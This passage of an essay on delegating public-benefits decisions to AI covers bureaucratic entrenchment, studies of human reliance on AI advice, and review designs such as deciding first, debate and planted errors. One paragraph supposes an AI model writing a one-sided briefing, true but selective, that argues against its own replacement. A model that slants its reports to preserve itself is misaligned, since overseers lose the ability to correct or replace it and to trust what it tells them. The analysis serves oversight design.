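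A slower transition would give people more time to notice and organise, but the argument depends mainly on how much AI eventually takes over. It also assumes that governments will not find other ways to protect people's influence, such as spreading the ownership of AI widely or keeping certain jobs for humans. Kulveit and colleagues think such measures are difficult, which does not rule them out.

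A persuasive AI delegate could make the delegation harder to reverse. Suppose a minister is considering whether to replace the model with officials, and her staff use the same model to prepare the briefing. Without stating anything false, it could describe the cost of recruitment in detail and give only one line to the claimants it had wrongly refused. The model would not need a wish to survive, since the bias towards similar models that Goel and colleagues found could have the same effect. A coded rule cannot write a briefing, so officials had to write the defence of Robodebt themselves.

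But officials have always written such defences. The economist William Niskanen argued in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) that bureaus seek larger budgets and can often get them because they know their costs better than the politicians who fund them. Suppose each flood-defence scheme costs £5.5 million. The first is worth £10 million to the public, the second £9 million, and so on down to £1 million for the tenth. A minister who knew all this would build five, for a net gain of £12.5 million. A department that can hide the cost of individual schemes might offer her all ten or none. Ten schemes cost £55 million and are worth £55 million, so she has no reason to refuse, and the department gets twice the budget it should have.

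Bureaus can also be hard to close. Herbert Kaufman found in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) that 148 of the 175 American federal organisations operating in 1923 still existed fifty years later. But David Lewis found in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) that 62 per cent of the agencies created since 1946 no longer existed, and that changes in political control were a major cause. A new government brings its own advisers, who owe the old bureau nothing. This safeguard would be weaker if those advisers all consulted the AI model whose future they were discussing.

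Schmitz and Bryson see some value in a bureaucracy's resistance to change, because it keeps services running when politicians are impulsive. Officials with differing moral views can also question orders or report wrongdoing, and widespread use of AI could reduce that variety of views. They also warn that a government may come to depend on a supplier that raises its prices, goes bankrupt or loses interest in the product.

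An experiment could help separate the old problem from a new one. Managers would read the same audit of a failing service and decide whether to close it. Some would also read a defence by the official who runs the service, and others would read one of equal length by the model that runs it, with the same reading time. If managers kept the service open more often when a model ran and defended it, persuasion would have weakened their power to take the decision back in a way that slowing down could not explain. A second test would ask a model to compare two systems, varying only which one it believed to be itself.

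An office would need a separate test to measure its dependence on the model. It could switch the model off for a week each year and see whether the staff could still decide claims. If they could not, the office would have lost its power to take the decision back, even if the model never produced an argument for anything. Ordinary software can cause the same loss once the people who knew the old procedure have retired.

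### Four ways to design the review

The first option is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some people had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than ordinary explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

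Deciding first can also make people stubborn. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion. An office that has people decide first should therefore send their disagreements with the AI to a colleague automatically.

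Suppose a reviewer working alone gets 70 of 100 claims right, the model gets 90 right, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 66 claims, 63 of them correctly. The other 34 go to a colleague. If she gets them all right, the office makes 97 correct decisions. But the model is already right on 27 of the 34, so she has to get at least 28 right for the office to do better than the model alone. She needs good evidence and plenty of time, and the first reviewer needs enough time to decide every claim from scratch. Slowing down restores some of the value of human review here, provided the office hides the model's answer until the first reviewer has recorded a decision.

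The AI could also give advice without an argument. The reviewer would see "refuse" and the relevant passages from the doctor's letter and the payslips, but no explanation of why refusal is right. In the experiment by Marusich and colleagues, explanations raised reliance but not accuracy, which supports this design. But GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning did help the radiologists, who could compare it with the scan. An office might reasonably keep the steps that a reviewer can check against the file and remove the rest.

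Courts have long used opposing advisers, and there is some evidence that these help with AI too. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to judge questions about a story they could not read in full. The judges were right 84 per cent of the time when two human debaters who had read the story argued for different answers, and 74 per cent of the time when a single adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong in half the cases. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models as the debaters. Human judges were then right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for people who saw neither the story nor the debate.

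Those questions had correct answers, and debaters could prove a point by quoting the story, which may not be possible in a dispute over what "substantially" means. Two copies of one model may also overlook the same sentence, so at least one adviser should be a person who has read the original file or spoken to the claimant.

Finally, the office can deliberately expose staff to AI failures. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated adviser. Those who saw the adviser fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, although this did not eliminate over-reliance. In the nuclear-crisis experiment, one earlier failure also seemed to make people warier.

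Airports continue this training on the job by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of real luggage. A benefits office could plant wrong recommendations among its real files and tell each reviewer straight away whether she had caught them. Real claims rarely provide such prompt feedback. The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements, or she will learn to look only for mistakes that appear on the page. The office would also need to remove every planted refusal before the letters went out.
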